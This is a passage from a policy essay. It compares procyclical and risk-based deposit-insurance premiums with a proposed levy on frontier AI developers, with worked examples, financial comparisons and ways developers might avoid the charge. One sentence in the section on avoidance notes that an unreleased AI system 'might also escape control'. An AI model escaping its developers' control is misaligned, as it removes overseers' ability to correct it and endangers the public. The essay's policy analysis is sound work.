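| 2 (recession) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On $900 million of deposits, the increase in the first year of the recession is $900,000 instead of $4.5 million. The bank pays the same extra amount in total, but most of it comes due after the recession.

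Real five-year contracts would cost more on average. Pennacchi estimated fair premiums for 42 banks from 1987 to 1996. They averaged 12.1 basis points of liabilities with one-year contracts and 16.0 with five-year contracts. The longer contracts also made the typical bank's premium much steadier, reducing its standard deviation from 18.0 basis points to 7.3. The extra cost compensates taxpayers for a worse risk, because the insurer would pay for failures in a recession without collecting much more from the surviving banks. The true averages were probably higher, because the sample included only banks whose shares traded throughout the decade and so left out banks that failed.

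Slow adjustment also weakens a bank's incentive to be careful. A bank that took enough risk to raise its fair rate by 27 basis points would pay only 5.4 basis points more in the first year, or $486,000 instead of $2.43 million. If it failed in the second year, it would never pay most of the difference. Pennacchi acknowledges this problem and suggests that regulators limit the length of contracts and watch banks with long contracts more closely.

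### Charging for risk relative to other banks

In *Optimal Pricing of Deposit Insurance*, Roy (2019) argues that banks should not pay more because of a recession they did not cause. The insurer would score each bank's safety out of 100, subtract the industry's average score, and set the premium from the difference. Roy illustrates this with three imaginary banks. The averages in the table give more weight to banks with more deposits, and the rates are in basis points.

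| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 | Bank 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score, normal times | 85 | 75 | 90 | 86.4 |
| Safety score, recession | 82.5 | 70 | 86 | 82.9 |
| Rate from own score, normal times | 5.6 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rate from own score, recession | 6.0 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Rate from relative score, normal times | 5.5 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Rate from relative score, recession | 5.3 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

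With relative scores, the average rate stays at 5.2 basis points and the riskiest bank still pays the most. Bank 1 pays slightly less in the recession even though it has become riskier, because the other two banks' risk has risen more.

This design can miss rising risk in a boom. If all three banks lowered their lending standards and lost 10 points each, their relative scores would not change and none would pay more. Yet banks that take the same risks are the most expensive for an insurer, because they fail together. The method also does not refill a depleted fund, so an insurer that needed more money would still have to raise the average rate.

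### Charging when banks take the risk

A premium that rises when a bank makes risky loans, rather than when the loans go bad, would be highest in a boom. The FDIC's large-bank scorecard, introduced in April 2011, moved in this direction by counting higher-risk assets. The FDIC (2012) explains that concentrated lending of this kind had contributed to failures and serious problems at large banks in the crisis. If risky lending raised the rate by 3 basis points for a bank with a $100 billion assessment base, the bank would pay an extra $30 million a year while its profits were still high.

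This works only for risks that the insurer recognizes at the time. Silicon Valley Bank bought its long-term bonds during a boom in deposits, and the scorecard treated them as a source of safety.

The FDIC has also been building the fund toward its 2 percent target to avoid another emergency increase, and it has suspended dividends to banks indefinitely. In a later rule, the FDIC said that a higher minimum ratio reduces the risk of "large, procyclical increases" in premiums. The plan depends on collecting enough in good years, but the premium cuts the agency proposed in June 2026, with the ratio still near 1.5 percent, would slow the fund's growth during good years. The new system has not yet faced a wave of failures like that of 2009.

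### When an AI levy would be high or low

An AI levy that recovered past losses would have the faults of the 1990s law in a more extreme form. No AI catastrophe has happened, so the charge would be zero until the first one, however dangerous AI systems became. Averaging losses over past years would not change this. Under Shaffer's fifty-year average, a first disaster costing $100 billion would add $2 billion a year to the industry's charges, but only after it happened. Friedman's shared liability would also charge developers only after a disaster.

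Trout's fee and Soares's premium, which depend on expected harm, could be high from the start but could still jump after an incident. If a near miss led experts to raise their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the charge would rise tenfold. That increase might be partly a sensible response to new evidence and partly panic, as when the FDIC in 1991 expected bank failures that did not happen.

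A fund for victims would add the other kind of increase. Suppose five developers have built a $10 billion fund and an accident uses $8 billion of it. Refilling it in two years would cost each developer an average of $800 million a year, including those whose systems had nothing to do with the accident. Over ten years, the average would be $160 million a year. Legislators could set a long period in advance rather than extend a short one during the emergency as happened in 2009.

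Developers could also face a funding slump without any accident, for instance if investors lost confidence in AI companies. The comparison with banks is weaker here. A recession makes a bank more likely to fail, which is the risk its premium covers, but a shortage of cash can make an AI system more dangerous only indirectly, for example if the developer cuts its safety staff, whose work brings in little revenue.

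A levy could protect safety work in a slump if the regulator lowered every developer's charge by the same amount. Suppose a careful developer normally pays $50 million a year and a careless one pays $350 million. Cutting both charges by $50 million would leave the careful developer with more cash, and its charge would still rise by $300 million if it dropped its precautions. Raising both charges by the same amount to refill a fund would take cash from the careful developer without making cuts to safety any more expensive.

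The regulator would also have to regrade developers quickly. If it regraded them only once a year, a developer about to run out of money could dismiss its safety staff in January and pay nothing extra until the following year.

Most of the remedies designed for banks would suit AI badly. With overlapping five-year contracts, four-fifths of a developer's charge could depend on systems it had already replaced. Relative scores would keep the average charge constant even if all developers raced to release more dangerous systems. Roy's justification for relative scores also fails for AI, because a handful of leading developers largely create the industry's average risk. Charging when a firm takes the risk is more promising, since a regulator could assess a developer before it trained or released a system, but the regulator would have to recognize the danger before anything had gone wrong.

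### Whether slower AI development would be a loss

The objection to procyclical bank premiums assumes that less lending during a recession does harm. Hess and Rhee cite earlier research for the view that banks make too many bad loans in booms and refuse too many good ones in downturns. On that view, a charge that reduces lending in a downturn stops projects worth funding.

People disagree about whether the same is true of AI. Soares, who wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI, would presumably welcome a charge that made companies slow down after an accident. Someone who expects AI to speed up medical research would object that people would die because of the delay. Calling an AI levy procyclical does not settle this disagreement.

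The evidence an incident provides about future harm matters more. Suppose that a planned system would earn $1 billion and might cause $20 billion of harm, and that an accident elsewhere leads the regulator to raise its estimate of the chance of that harm from 2 percent to 10 percent. The expected harm rises from $400 million to $2 billion, which is more than the system would earn. A charge that rises with expected harm would stop the system, and if the new estimate is right, society would be no worse off without it.

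A surcharge to refill a fund has no such justification, because it could stop the same system even if the accident had revealed nothing about its risks. An increase during a funding slump lacks that justification too. Even people who want AI development to slow down have reason to object if the charge leads developers to cut safety staff first, or if the work moves to companies that do not pay it, as wholesale funding moved to the uninsured branches of foreign banks in 2011.

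## What a levy might do to developers' safety spending

A levy gives a developer a financial reason to take a precaution only if the precaution reduces the levy by more than it costs. An example with invented figures shows how much this depends on the rate schedule.

### An illustrative levy on three developers

Suppose three developers could each cause a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. The annual chance is 0.05 percent for the safest developer, 0.1 percent for the middle one and 0.2 percent for the riskiest. A levy equal to the full expected loss would charge them $0.5 billion, $1 billion and $2 billion a year. The riskiest developer would cut its levy by $1.5 billion a year if it became as safe as the safest.

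The government could raise the same $3.5 billion by charging the three developers in proportion to the rates in the FDIC's first risk-based schedule, which ran from 23 to 31 basis points. If the middle developer's rate were 27, the riskiest would pay only $0.35 billion more than the safest. If all three qualified for a best category with a zero rate, as about 95 percent of banks did from 1996 to 2006, no developer could reduce its levy by becoming safer.

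Suppose the riskiest developer can become as safe as the safest by adopting a measure that costs it $0.6 billion a year, including income lost by releasing its systems later. The measure is worth having because it prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm a year.

| Schedule | Yearly charges, safest to riskiest | Saving from matching the safest | Result after paying for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
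| Full expected loss | $0.5, $1 and $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Gain of $0.9 billion |
| 1993 proportions | $0.99, $1.17 and $1.34 billion | $0.35 billion | Loss of $0.25 billion |
| Zero-rate best category | Nothing | Nothing | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The measure is worth its cost only under the first schedule. Even under that schedule, the middle developer would reject the measure, because matching the safest developer would save it just $0.5 billion. On these figures, rejecting it is the right decision, since the measure would prevent only $0.5 billion of expected harm.

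The results depend heavily on the probabilities, which nobody can measure. The next table shows how they change if all three developers are ten times safer or ten times more dangerous.

| Yearly chance for the riskiest developer | Saving at full expected loss | Saving with 1993 proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $0.15 billion | $0.035 billion |
| 0.2% | $1.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 2% | $15 billion | $3.5 billion |

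Compression changes the decision only when the riskiest developer's chance of causing a catastrophe is between about 0.08 and 0.35 percent. Below that range neither schedule would cover the measure's cost, and above it both would. In those cases, the regulator's estimate of the overall danger matters more than how steeply the charges rise.

Errors in the regulator's estimates could lead developers to spend too little or too much on safety. If the original figures were true but the regulator's estimates were ten times too low, the riskiest developer would skip a measure that prevents $1.5 billion of expected harm. If the estimates were ten times too high, it would have reason to spend up to $15 billion to prevent the same harm. Grading errors would also weaken the levy's incentive. If the regulator confused the safest and riskiest grades a third of the time, the average saving at full price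 would fall from $1.5 billion to about $0.5 billion, which is less than the measure costs.

### How the sums compare with developers' finances

These are small amounts for the leading developers. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the part due within a year at $70 billion. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It expects revenue to grow from $35 billion to about $105 billion over the same two years (Dina, *OpenAI expects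 $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, 2026).

| Budget | Amount | Saving of $1.5 billion as a share | Saving of $0.35 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expected revenue, 2026 | $35 billion | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion a year | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's commitments due within a year | $70 billion | 2.1% | 0.5% |

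In principle these shares should not matter, because a company that wants to make money should spend $0.6 billion to save $1.5 billion whether its revenue is $3 billion or $300 billion. But managers may overlook sums that are small relative to revenue, and a larger business loses more from each week of delay.

The extra premiums that thrifts paid in the 1990s took about a fifth of their returns. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable costs, was 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter, or about $10 billion at an annual rate. A charge of $2 billion a year would take a similar share. The same comparison can't be made for OpenAI, which has no profit.

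But a fifth of current profit matters less to investors who are paying for growth. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December 2026, according to Dina. If investors valued a saving of $1.5 billion a year at twenty times that, it would add $30 billion, or about 2 percent, to the value of a company of that size.

The profit lost to delay could easily exceed the saving. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A developer growing at that pace would have about $7 billion a year less revenue if a precaution put it one month behind, and at a 15 percent margin, about $1.1 billion less profit. A saving of $1.5 billion would therefore offset roughly six weeks of delay, and a saving of $0.35 billion roughly ten days. A developer that feared permanently losing customers to a rival would estimate a higher cost of delay.

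In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that this race distorts developers' decisions more than their inability to pay for a disaster does. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, had earlier treated that inability as the main problem. He now doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. That is a guess about two people, and it does not quite test a levy, because a levy would fall as a company became more careful and the cash requirement he imagines would not.

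A levy might have more influence on a developer that was short of money. OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in early December, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A saving of $1.5 billion would be 7.5 percent of that round. But Trout expects that companies fighting to survive will worry more about falling behind than about rare disasters. The saving would have to arrive soon, and with some certainty, to influence them.

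The levy would at least reduce what a developer loses by being careful. In the example, the safest developer pays $1.5 billion a year less than its riskiest rival and can spend the difference on computing power or lower prices. The levy could also help managers who already want to spend more on safety. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI (*Form S-1*, 2026). With a levy, some precautions would serve all three.

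### What developers already spend on safety

Developers publish very little about their safety budgets. One of the few figures comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautions that this share does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

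If a developer spent $10 billion a year on computing power for research and 6 percent of that went to safety, the safety share would be $600 million, the same as the cost of the measure in the example. Adopting the measure would then double its spending on computing power for safety. A levy that is small compared with a $45 billion cash burn could therefore be large enough to pay for a big increase in safety work.

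Other measures are rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that investment in safety roles appeared negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems. Counts of published papers are unreliable because companies choose what to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which presents one such count, calls the link between its count and the real quantity dubious.

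A levy that rewarded every kind of safety work would pay developers partly for improvements they would have made anyway. Trout points out that companies already have a commercial reason to stop chatbots from inventing facts, because customers notice and business users hesitate to use them. But precautions against rare catastrophes attract few customers, and rivals can copy much of the research. In a survey he cites, 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

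### How developers might avoid the charge

Thrifts in the 1990s replaced some of their deposits with premium-free loans, and developers would look for similar savings. Owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas also looked for savings when insurers raised their premiums. They installed new roofs, according to Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, but they also accepted higher deductibles, which reduce a premium without making a building safer.

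If the levy gave a discount for safety spending, developers would classify more of their work as safety. With a discount of 25 cents per dollar, a developer that relabeled $1 billion of ordinary research would save $250 million. Dean and Larsen (2026) faced this problem in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which proposes a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. They would count any work that made AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also made AI safer. Companies would log every computing job, outside auditors would check the records, and public reports would describe a random sample of the projects that companies had not classed as capabilities research.

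Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. That error could still be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported. It would be simpler to give no credit for spending and instead grade the precautions the money buys.

Tomei and colleagues expect risk-based insurance to make "safety-washing" less appealing to developers. An insurer has a reason to detect it, because grading a developer too leniently means paying more in claims than the premiums cover. A government office that collects a levy but pays no claims loses no money by grading leniently, so someone else would have to check its grades.

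A charge on sales or released models would also miss the systems that a developer keeps for its own use. These can be very valuable. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to IT之家. A system might also escape control or be stolen even if it is never released. The charge would therefore have to begin when a developer trains a system, as it would under Trout's earlier proposal for a fee on training runs. The regulator would also need access inside the company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. A levy could make such access compulsory for every developer.

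Developers might also train their systems abroad. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to shop for the lowest rates and move their computing offshore. Even within one country, a charge on the data centers a developer owns would miss the computing power it rents or uses through an affiliate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some leading developers mainly use rented capacity. The best way to limit this avoidance would be to charge for all the computing power a developer's corporate group uses anywhere in the world, and to require payment before the developer can sell in the country. A foreign developer that gave its models away would still avoid the charge.

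Revenue is harder to move abroad if the government counts sales where the customers are, but the levy must define revenue strictly. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October 2026, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. A levy on revenue should use audited sales for a completed period rather than a company's projection.

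A developer could also improve only what the regulator scores. If the score included tests for biological misuse but not protection against theft of its models, the developer would move money from security to passing the tests. To discourage this, the regulator could change the tests each year, keep some of them secret and inspect without notice. But if the tests are secret, a developer cannot set out to lower its charge by fixing a particular weakness, because it does not know which weaknesses count. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the list of dangers that the score covers and keep the individual tests secret.

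### A schedule with only a few payers

A levy might fall on as few as five companies, the number in Epoch AI's data on the largest developers. In the example, a better grade is worth $1.5 billion a year to the riskiest developer, so a $50 million lobbying campaign would be worth its cost if it had more than about a 3 percent chance of winning that grade for a single year.

With so few payers, each developer can also work out how much more it would pay if another's grade changed. If the levy with 1993 proportions had to keep raising $3.5 billion and the riskiest developer became as safe as the safest, the government would have to raise all the rates. The other two developers would pay about $110 million and $130 million more, and the one that improved would save about $240 million, rather than the $350 million it would save if rates stayed the same. Its rivals would therefore have a reason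 to challenge its better grade whether the grade was lenient, in which case the challenge could help the regulator, or deserved. If revenue could vary, one developer's better grade would not raise the others' payments, and they would not have this reason to challenge it.

A developer's rate could also become a public verdict on the company, because a listed developer could hardly hide a $2 billion charge from its shareholders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and placed Mistral last. A European levy that followed those grades would charge its highest rate to Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, which governments might find hard to accept. The publicity could also strengthen the levy, since customers might leave a company with a bad grade.

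In the same index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Under a levy based on rankings, a developer could pay more because its rivals had improved. Grading each developer against a fixed standard would avoid this and let them all pay less if they all became safer.

The regulator may also fear driving a developer out of business. Trout writes that American administrations of both parties increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. A charge of $2 billion would probably not bankrupt a leading developer, since it would add about 4 percent to OpenAI's cash burn. But if a developer had a 2 percent chance each year of causing the catastrophe, the full charge would be $20 billion, more than half of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026. The regulator would then face the most pressure to lower the top rate when the danger was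 greatest.

Payment in shares would reduce that pressure, because a developer would not have to cut staff to raise the cash. Soares suggested something similar. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax in stock on large AI companies, though the tax would not depend on risk.

### Whether minimum standards would do more

A government could instead require precautions directly, through minimum standards or a license that a developer needs before it trains or releases a system. In the example, a rule requiring the $0.6 billion measure would make the riskiest developer adopt it whichever schedule applied. The regulator would have to decide that the measure was worth requiring, but not calculate a yearly bill for each company.

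A rule may also work better than a levy when developers are racing each other. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not build AI that can improve itself. A developer in that position might pay a levy rather than slow down and lose its place. A rule that stopped it and all its rivals at the same point would remove much of the reason to hurry, although developers in other countries might carry on.

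The main argument for a levy is that a standard offers no reward for doing more than it requires. If all three developers in the example reached a yearly chance of 0.05 percent, each would still owe $0.5 billion at full price. Any of them could save another $250 million a year by halving its risk again, perhaps with a precaution the regulator had never considered. This matters in a field where methods change quickly. But the developer would save money only if the regulator recognized the improvement and had a lower rate to offer. A levy that put every licensed developer in one category would give them no more reason to reduce risk than the license already does.

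A uniform standard can also require too much safety spending from some developers. The middle developer in the example would have to spend $600 million to prevent $500 million of expected harm, while under a levy it could choose not to. The $100 million loss is small compared with the uncertainty in the probabilities, so avoiding it is a weak reason to prefer a levy.

Another argument for a tax is political. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. They still regard taxes as an addition to other rules rather than a substitute.

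American nuclear power combines the two approaches. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, which now uses the inspections to help set premiums. The federal regulator can revoke a plant's license if this pressure fails. Trout recounts that the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing damaging information to the regulator.

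Trout credits this system with raising safety across the industry, but its history does not show how much of the improvement came from the premiums and how much from the inspections, the threat to licenses and the shock of the accident. It does suggest that charges due only after a disaster may give companies too little reason to act beforehand. Since 1975 the law had required plant owners to share the cost of a very large accident after it happened, but according to Trout, they formed no effective body to police one another until they had been through Three Mile Island and had begun paying premiums in advance.

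A levy without a license would also let a rich developer pay to take an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 is about $105 billion, so a company of that size might be able to pay $20 billion a year and keep running a 2 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. A license could forbid any risk above a set limit, and a levy could charge for the risk that remained.
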